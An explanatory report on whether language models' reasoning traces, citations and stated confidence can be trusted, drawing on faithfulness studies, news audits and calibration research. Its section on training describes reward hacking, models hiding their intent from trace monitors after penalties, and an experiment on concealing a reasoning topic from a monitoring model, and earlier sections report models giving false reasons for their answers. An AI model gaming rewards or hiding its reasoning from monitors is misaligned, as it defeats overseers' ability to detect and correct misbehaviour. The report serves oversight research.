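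*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why the extra text helps. A language model performs a fixed number of layers of calculation for each token, so it cannot do more calculation for a token when the problem is harder. It can, however, write down a partial result and use it to calculate later tokens. An easy question may need twenty tokens of working, while a logic puzzle with many dead ends may need several thousand.

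A trace can fail as a process explanation even though it comes before the answer, enters the calculation and often contains steps that lead to the result. The question, $x$, also appears in the second factor of the formula, so the model can answer straight from the question and ignore the trace, or something in the question can sway the answer without appearing in the trace. A trace also does not describe the calculation behind each of its own tokens. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written "36 + 59 = 95" in a trace, the line would have recorded that the model did the sum at that point, but not the two parallel paths it used.

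### What current products show

By late 2026, some services return the model's whole reasoning trace and others only a summary. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) compares several of them. OpenAI's hosted service returns summaries and an encrypted record that customers cannot read but the model can use to continue from earlier reasoning. Services for three Chinese models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3, return the reasoning text itself. Google used to show developers Gemini's full trace but replaced it with a summary, which annoyed the user who posted *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability* on its developer forum.

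Vercel, a cloud company that offers access to many models, documents a setting that lets developers request reasoning summaries from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The developer of a chatbot decides whether its users see the summaries, so two products built on the same model can show different amounts of reasoning.

OpenAI does release raw traces from gpt-oss, its open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the model to return the trace unless a request excludes it, and says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

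OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the older models o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of a model's reasoning. OpenAI gave a fuller account when it launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It wanted to monitor a reasoning trace that it had not trained to please users, and it also cited user experience and competitive advantage. The commercial motive is easy to believe, given the risk that competitors will copy the model.

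Readers who have only a summary cannot tell what it leaves out. The benefits office could give a claimant a short summary without much harm if its auditor could read the full trace, but the auditor cannot read an encrypted one. An organisation that needs to inspect traces therefore has to choose a service that returns them unencrypted, or run an open-weight model itself.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

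To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers change the reasoning, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes into it. The effect varied greatly between tasks. Answers to algebra problems often changed, while answers to easy science questions mostly stayed the same, which suggests that the model did not need the steps it had written for the science questions.

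*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen3, all open models. The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, each with one item that almost always appeared in the answer, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then added a sentence to the model's reasoning trace, stating a decision to leave this item out and the reason for it. The reason was extreme in some runs (a hatred of humans) and plausible in others, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model continued from the added sentence as if it had written it.

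The expected item appeared in more than 99% of answers without the insertion. With the insertion, 56% to 93% of answers left the item out, depending on the model and the kind of reason. DeepSeek-R1 left it out least often, especially when the reason was plausible.

This shows that a trace can determine an answer, but the test made that easy because the inserted text stated a firm decision, and there is no correct list of great scientists that would expose a bad step. In a mathematics problem, a model may notice a planted error and recover. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models corrected their own mistakes without mentioning it, so their answers followed from a different calculation than the one in the trace.

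### Does the trace mention everything that mattered?

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that the reasoning a model writes before its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. They prompted models to write out their steps and gave them worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote reasons for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

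In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to a lack of space.

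Hao and colleagues caused the model to omit Einstein by inserting a reason into its reasoning trace, then asked it directly why it had not mentioned him. Depending on the model, only 1% to 18% of replies cited the inserted reason when it was extreme, and 14% to 71% did when it was plausible. The other replies gave a different reason, such as that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century.

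These rates may be somewhat too low for DeepSeek-R1. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the question when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 altered runs. If they asked it every time, the total includes answers that mentioned Einstein and had no omission to explain. Counting only the omissions could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons from 35% to about 63%. For extreme reasons, every model would still be below 20%.

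In this experiment, users would have found the real cause by reading the trace, but asking "why?" would usually have given them a false one. A chatbot that hides the trace and invites follow-up questions therefore gives users the less reliable explanation.

The trace may not be available to the model when a user asks a follow-up question. OpenAI's guide to o3 and o4-mini describes conversations in which the system discards the reasoning after each turn. DeepSeek's service, according to Conklin and North, ignores earlier reasoning unless the developer has given the model tools to use. Without the trace, the model can only infer from the conversation what its reasons might have been. For its answers to draw on the trace, the system has to store the trace and put it back into the model's input. Testers still have to compare the answers with the trace.

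### Is a trace an explanation at all?

Fazl Barez and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a model's reasoning trace does not by itself explain its answer. They wrote that a network's calculations run in parallel across many units, while a trace presents one sequence of steps, so there is no reason to expect the two to match. They considered traces useful, but said a doctor or a court should not accept one as an account of why the model gave its answer unless other evidence confirms it.

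METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that traces can be informative in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It pointed out that a model can use a simple hint without reasoning through it, so the hint need not appear in the trace. When METR repeated the experiment with hints that the model had to work through to get an answer, the traces nearly always showed that work.

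In a later post, METR (2025) described an experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind that fits this result. They told a model to solve a difficult science question while making its reasoning appear to be about another subject. A second model then looked for the hidden subject. Without help, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed to hide the subject from the second model. They needed the trace to solve the problem, and it is hard to work through a chemistry question in writing without revealing the subject.

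The two positions are compatible because they are right about different tasks. METR is right about long calculations, multi-step plans and complicated attempts to cheat, where the model depends on the written steps. Barez and colleagues are right about judgements that a model can make without writing anything, such as whether a review is positive, which hotel suits a family or which applicant seems more reliable. For these judgements, the trace may contain good reasons that had no effect on the answer.

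A question's apparent difficulty is a poor guide to whether the model needed its written reasoning. In Anthropic's study, traces mentioned the hint less often on the harder of two sets of questions, probably because a hint gives away the answer to a hard question as easily as to an easy one. A better check is to run the same questions with the trace switched off or cut short. If accuracy falls sharply, the model needed the written steps, but if it barely changes, the trace may have been unnecessary.

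Many real decisions mix the two. Suppose the benefits office let a reasoning model assess claims. The trace would probably show the model adding up the claimant's income and comparing it with the limit, because it needs to do that sum. If the model also had to judge whether the claimant's account was believable, a foreign surname could lower its estimate without being mentioned in the trace. An auditor could trust the trace to reveal an arithmetic mistake, but would have to change the surname and run the claim again to test for discrimination.

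A trace's usefulness also depends on the reader's purpose. If a company monitors thousands of AI agents for cheating, traces that reveal only some of the cheating still help, because the company can fix each case it finds. A person whose claim was refused has only one trace, and it may omit the reason they need for an appeal.

### When training changes what the trace reveals

Training can also make a trace less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) examines reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a coding model may write a program that passes the tests without doing the job. A weaker model could detect this by reading the first model's trace, often far better than by watching its actions alone. But agents penalised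 for revealing such plans in their traces "hide their intent while continuing to misbehave", according to the researchers, as quoted by thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

Google later produced the same effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes at length:

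| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the trace | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the trace did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An engineer who searched only the traces for talk of hacking would have concluded that the model was hacking less, when it was probably hacking more. If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were about 460 unmentioned hacks by the end for every 112 at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the trace, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the trace probably caused the fall.

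Before the penalty took effect, the model mentioned almost 89% of its reward hacks. This is the newest measurement to compare with Anthropic's hint study, and it is much more encouraging. In a separate experiment in that 2025 study, Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models to exploit a planted hint for reward, and in most settings the traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so the gap does not prove that traces have become more complete. It may be partly because a model can copy a planted answer without working anything out, but often has to plan a way around a programming test.

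Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has accidentally made the same mistake as Google several times, and that OpenAI appears to have avoided it. Companies with a policy of leaving traces alone therefore need technical checks on what each part of the training process can read.

### Keeping the trace separate from what users read

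It is better not to reward or penalise a trace for its content if anyone will later rely on it to find problems. Raw traces can contain rude, confused or embarrassing sentences, and a company that displays them has a reason to train those sentences away. It is safer to leave the trace as it is and make any improvements in a separate summary for users. This is the best argument for summaries, but it holds only if people looking for problems can still read the original trace.

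Separation reduces the risk but does not remove it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in simple artificial settings that penalised only the final output. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated, it stopped mentioning this in its reasoning too. For more ordinary reinforcement learning, *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* describes some experiments in which reasoning traces became less informative and others in which they did not.

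Developers therefore have to measure the effect for each model. They can plant shortcuts in test tasks, then count how often the model takes one and how often its trace mentions it, before and after each change to the training. A drop in mentions is an improvement only if the model also takes fewer shortcuts.

Buyers cannot see how a developer trained a model, but they can ask whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning trace. They can also test how easily the model changes its reasoning text on request. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at making such changes, on a test that did not exist when Google released the model. A model with this ability could more easily keep something out of its trace, though it may not do so.

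### Making a long trace readable

Even a complete trace is of little use if it is too long for people to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small model based on DeepSeek-R1 writes more than 15,000 tokens on average for a mathematics question. The paper's system, also called ReTrace, turns such a trace into an interactive diagram.

ReTrace splits the model's reasoning at its line breaks and numbers the pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro then groups them into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and settling on a final answer. It also writes a short summary of each phase and of the smaller stages within it. One view shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them on a timeline, where the length of each phase matches its number of steps. Users can click through the summaries to the original text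 in both views.

Eighteen people, most of them from technical fields, each read three reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, one as plain text, one as blocks and one as a timeline. The model produced the traces while answering a reading question, a simple sum and a logic puzzle.

| Measure (median unless stated) | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy, from 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
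| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking, in percentage points | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Perceived workload, from 0 to 100 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| People who found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| People who judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the diagrams. One compared the plain trace to a book without chapters, and several were surprised by how much of the text was repeated checking. In the reading question, checking and refinement made up 88% of the steps. So a reader could often skip most of a trace once the diagram showed where the solution was.

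The improvement in understanding is less certain than it appears in the table. Participants estimated the share of checking much more accurately with a chart that displayed that share, so they only had to read it off. They were worse at locating the step where the model became confident with the timeline than with plain text, and neither diagram saved them a significant amount of time. They also depended on Gemini's grouping and summaries, which could leave out a contradiction that was visible in the original.

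Felder and colleagues do not claim that the traces accurately describe the model's internal processes. A clear diagram of an incomplete trace is still incomplete, and it may look more authoritative than the trace itself. The study also could not establish whether ReTrace helps people catch mistakes, because the questions were so easy that almost everyone judged the answers correctly without it.

Conklin and North plan to test how showing a model's reasoning affects whether people accept its advice. Their prototype places each answer beside the available reasoning and shows the steps in a graph, with each step linked to the passage it came from. Participants will use ordinary chat, chat with the raw reasoning or the prototype, and will receive both correct and incorrect advice. The researchers intend to count how often people accept incorrect advice and reject correct advice.

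## Giving users sources and stated confidence to check an answer

A patient who asks a chatbot about a tablet wants to know whether the answer is right, and may not care how the model reached it. A link to the manufacturer's leaflet helps them check the answer more than a long reasoning trace does. A source gives the reader something outside the model to compare the answer with, and a stated confidence helps them decide which answers to check first. Neither has to reveal how the model works, so both can help people use a system that nobody can inspect. But the source has to contain the statement it accompanies, and the stated confidence has to match how often the system is right.

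### How a chatbot produces an answer with citations

Chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) search for material, select passages, generate an answer from them and attach links. Some then check that each linked passage supports its sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) used Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. The researchers' software divided Wikipedia into 100-token passages and used keyword matching to find 30 for each question. A neural network re-ranked these, and the model received the top five. It predicted which passages were relevant and which to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote it again with them.

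An early mistake limits every later step. If the search misses the current leaflet, the model cannot cite it. Dividing a page into passages may separate a dose from the heading that restricts it to adults. The link would then lead to the right page, even though the model received only part of the instruction.

Some systems cite as they write, and others look for sources afterwards. Wallat and colleagues also describe systems that combine the two. These retrieve documents, write an answer from them, and then run a second, independent search to find the citations. An engineer therefore can't assume that the retrieved documents in the log are the ones the answer cites.

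To verify a sentence, a second model usually reads it alongside the cited passage and judges whether the sentence follows from the passage. If it does not, the system can delete the sentence, search again or mark the sentence as unsupported. This second model also makes mistakes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared a more elaborate automated check with human judgements of 50 sentences, using six possible labels, and found that the two matched on 76% of the sentences.

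### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, leaving out statements that need no citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

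In the following invented answer about a tablet, document 1 is the leaflet, document 2 lists a pharmacy's opening hours and document 3 is a storage guide.

| Sentence | Citations | What the cited documents contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet twice a day. | 1 | The same instruction | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Take it with food and avoid alcohol. | 1 | The advice about food, nothing about alcohol | No | 0 of 1 |
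| If you miss a dose, skip it. | 1, 2 | The leaflet agrees; the opening hours are irrelevant | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The tablets are safe in pregnancy. | None | | No | None |
| Store them below 25 °C and away from light. | 1, 3 | The leaflet gives the temperature; the guide mentions light | Yes | 2 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. The last row follows a common rule that counts a citation if it supplies a necessary part of a statement that the citations together fully support.

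Neither figure reflects how much harm an error could do. The unsupported sentence about pregnancy is the most dangerous one in the answer, but it lowers recall only as much as an unsupported sentence about storage would. Neither figure counts omissions, such as a warning in the leaflet that the answer leaves out. Both measure whether the cited sources support the answer, not whether it is true, so an answer that accurately cites a false web page gets a perfect score. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

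### When a correct citation is unfaithful

A model may answer from its training and then find a document to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In their example, a model that learned Germany's capital in training receives one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. If it answers from memory and cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement.

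A reader cannot tell a faithful citation from one that is correct but unfaithful, so Wallat and colleagues ran an experiment to test for the difference. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage that did not otherwise support the statement, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, and in 57% when it was a passage the model had classified as relevant but had not cited before.

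Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

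They also ran each question without the planted words and subtracted the result, a control that the first study lacked. In one version of the test, they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer every time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the planted words did not cause the high rate. In the main version, they planted words in passages that the model had not cited for the sentence in question. The model then cited the passage for that sentence because of the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages.

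Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which is more than their test can establish. The test measures how often a citation moves when someone plants words in a passage as bait, and ordinary documents contain no such bait. A citation that doesn't move may still be unfaithful, because the model could have answered from memory and then matched the answer to the right passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the planted words are in a passage, citing it is partly justified for a model told to answer from the passages. The test does support the conclusion that these models choose some citations by matching words.

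The same study tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. None cited sources more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of 7 points or more, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because an agent that found the right answer but attached the wrong link still received its full reward.

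A correct citation is enough for someone who only wants to check a fact, even if the citation is unfaithful, meaning that the model did not base its answer on the cited document. Faithfulness matters when the documents change. If a hospital corrects the dose in its guideline, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old dose with a link to the new guideline. A model that starts from a remembered answer may also cite a passage that agrees with it and ignore one that does not. Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine, readers may find it hard to judge whether a complex document supports a statement.

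A builder can test for this by changing the dose in a copy of the guideline, for example from 5 mg to 7 mg, and asking again. If the answer is still 5 mg, the model did not take the dose from the document. Finding where in its training data the dose came from is a harder problem.

### What audits of assistants have found

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang at Stanford had people check the citations of four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Recall ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for Perplexity. Answers that seemed more useful to readers tended to have worse citations, perhaps because a system that stays close to its sources writes less fluently. All four products have since changed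 or closed.

One of the largest audits of news answers is EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45%. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31% of answers:

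| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | Answers with any significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

Some links led to pages that did not exist, and others led to real pages that did not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called the second kind "ceremonial citations". For a question about the Gulf of America, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one on a mumps outbreak. Among answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. In a reply about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity invented or altered three quotations and attached BBC links to the passage.

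The broadcasters had a stake in the results because they want AI companies to treat their work differently, and they were partly judging how the assistants used that work. They also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. Still, anyone can check whether a cited page exists or a quotation is real. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% to 37%, but the two rounds are not directly comparable because the first used paid versions of three of the assistants.

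The German broadcaster DW reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the study on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still gave the 2025 results, which describe models that the companies have since replaced.

For a newer audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots were inconsistent in attributing claims to sources, sometimes presented outdated information as current, and gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot gives an English rule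 to a reader in Scotland, where the rule is different, the linked source will still support the answer.

### Long reports with many citations

Deep research systems search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses these systems and ordinary chatbots cited were fabricated. It also collects results from other tests. On one benchmark, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. On another, which used questions from Perplexity's customers, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

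Fabricated links can inflate these scores if an audit skips links that lead nowhere. Suppose a report has 100 links, of which 10 are fabricated and 81 support their claims. The audit would score the report at 90% (81 of 90), but a reader who clicked all 100 links would find that only 81 support their claims.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for the point at which errors enter. In the open-source systems they examined, some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Each agent works from another's summary, so facts and citations can change on the way. The researchers compared sampled sentences with what the agent in question had received, and sorted the mistakes into four kinds:

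- The agent's input does not fully support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that already lacked a citation.
- The sentence has support in the input but carries no citation.
- The sentence has citations but lacks some that it needs.

Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. But much of what these agents write never reaches the report, and the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About a third of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were faulty or missing citations.

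The researchers told the orchestrator not to use uncited material and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. These two simple changes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and citation precision by 3 to 7, without reducing the quality of the reports.

Better links help only the readers who open them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Kim and colleagues found that sources can make people less likely to accept wrong answers, but opening a ten-page document to check one sentence is slow.

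### Matching each claim to its evidence

PaperTrail is designed to make checking easier for scientists who ask a chatbot about research papers (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026). A language model divides each paper into separate claims, and software collects nearby evidence for them. When the chatbot answers a question, the system also divides the answer into claims and matches them to the papers' claims. Users can click on a claim in the answer to see its match. A side panel shows relevant claims from the papers in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it omits them, and a bar shows the proportion included. Ordinary citations cannot show omissions because they are attached to sentences in the answer.

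The researchers compared PaperTrail with an interface that linked sentences to passages, as commercial products do. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used both. They had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks, which involved improving a language model's draft about four papers on Mars exploration.

| Measure (average) | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
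| Similarity of the final text to the draft, where 1 means no edits | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and final text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail but did not edit its text more. Over half mentioned a lack of time, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less. Others found the screen cluttered.

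Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, but the number of edits is a poor measure of whether people relied on the draft appropriately. A participant who checked every sentence and found them all sound should have changed nothing. The researchers did not count how many errors people corrected, so their results cannot show whether lower trust was beneficial. The matching is also imperfect. The extraction step recovered 62% of the reference claims in one set of scientific texts and 88% in another. The system flags doubtful evidence by measuring how similar two texts are, but a sentence can closely resemble a finding and still contradict it.

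### Where a confidence figure comes from

Systems can estimate confidence in three main ways. The most direct is to use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives "B" a probability of 0.7, that can serve as its confidence in B. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways, each with its own probability. A model might give 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It is Paris" and 0.1 to "The city is Paris". Its total probability for Paris is then 0.9, although no single wording has more than 0.5.

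Reasoning models add a complication. The trace often settles on an answer before the model writes it out, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 even if the model hesitated for pages. The number needed is the probability of the answer $y$ to question $x$ over all the traces $z$ that the model might have written:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Nobody can add up every possible trace, but a program can ask the question several times and count the answers. This is the second method. If eight replies out of ten recommend 5 mg, one 10 mg and one 50 mg, the estimated confidence in 5 mg is 80%. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford refined the idea in 2024 by grouping replies that mean the same thing and calculating how widely they spread over the groups:

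$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$. The result, called semantic entropy, is 0 if all the replies agree and about 0.64 in the example. It works even when the answers are worded differently, but asking ten times takes about ten times as much computation. It also misses mistakes the model makes consistently, such as repeating a false claim it learned in training.

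The third method is to have the model state its confidence, as a number or in words such as "I'm fairly sure". This takes almost no extra work and works with any chatbot, but the model generates the statement as it does any other text, and it may not match the model's internal probabilities. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite earlier tests in which models were often overconfident in such statements, especially on subjects that require specialised knowledge. The journalists in the EBU's study found the same problem. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this had not happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a film, although two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of eight days.

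### Calibration

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To test this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with each group's accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 57 | 57% | 3 points |
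| 80% | 200 | 144 | 72% | 8 points |
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% | 15 points |

This system is overconfident, most of all when it appears surest. Averaging the gaps, with each weighted by its number of answers, gives the expected calibration error:

$$\frac{100 \times 3 + 200 \times 8 + 200 \times 15}{500} = 9.8 \text{ points}$$

Good calibration is not enough to make stated confidence useful. The system is right 72% of the time, so if it attached "72%" to every answer, its calibration error would be almost zero. Users would know that some answers are wrong, but not which ones to check. To help them choose, the system must give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, a property called discrimination.

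Calibration can also change with training and subject. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before the training that made it into an assistant, and much less so afterwards. A health chatbot might be calibrated on average but overconfident about rare drugs, so its developers need a separate calibration table for the questions where mistakes do the most harm.

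### How often models guess

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. In the EBU's study, assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU cites OpenAI researchers' explanation that training and tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

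By late 2026, leading models differed greatly in this respect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions not answered correctly that a model answered wrongly instead of admitting it didn't know.

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
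| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% | October 2026 |

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model can't answer correctly, so a model with a higher rate can still give fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while another answers 400 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest. The first gives 59 wrong answers and the second 66. But when the second model can't answer correctly, it usually signals this to the user, while the first usually gives a wrong answer. If a wrong answer could injure someone and a human expert can take over, a low rate may matter more than answering more questions correctly.

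### What people infer from confidence

A model's answers may not convey its internal confidence, even when that confidence is a useful guide to whether they are correct. In a study published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy and were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell which answers were right.

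The researchers then changed the wording to express low, medium or high confidence according to the model's probabilities, which narrowed both gaps. This approach depends on the probabilities being a good estimate of whether an answer is correct, since misplaced tentative wording would also mislead people.

The wording of stated doubt also matters. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People may read the impersonal phrase as a comment on medical knowledge in general rather than a warning about the particular answer. Even with the first-person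 wording, some participants still accepted wrong answers.

Designers can also mark the doubtful part of an answer. In a 2023 experiment at Microsoft Research, people compared cars using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong measurements. Colour-coding the figures by the model's confidence helped them notice the errors. Highlighting every improbable word works less well, since it can flag correct text such as an unusual variable name. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers code suggestions from a language model and highlighted either the tokens with the lowest probability or those that a second model predicted a programmer would need to change. Highlighting the predicted changes helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted edits, but highlighting the low-probability tokens brought no clear benefit over unhighlighted code.

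Showing uncertainty can also make people doubt correct answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise a comparison in which marking uncertain tokens reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues describe an older experiment in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions. Even if answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time, users can't tell from the score which fifth are wrong.

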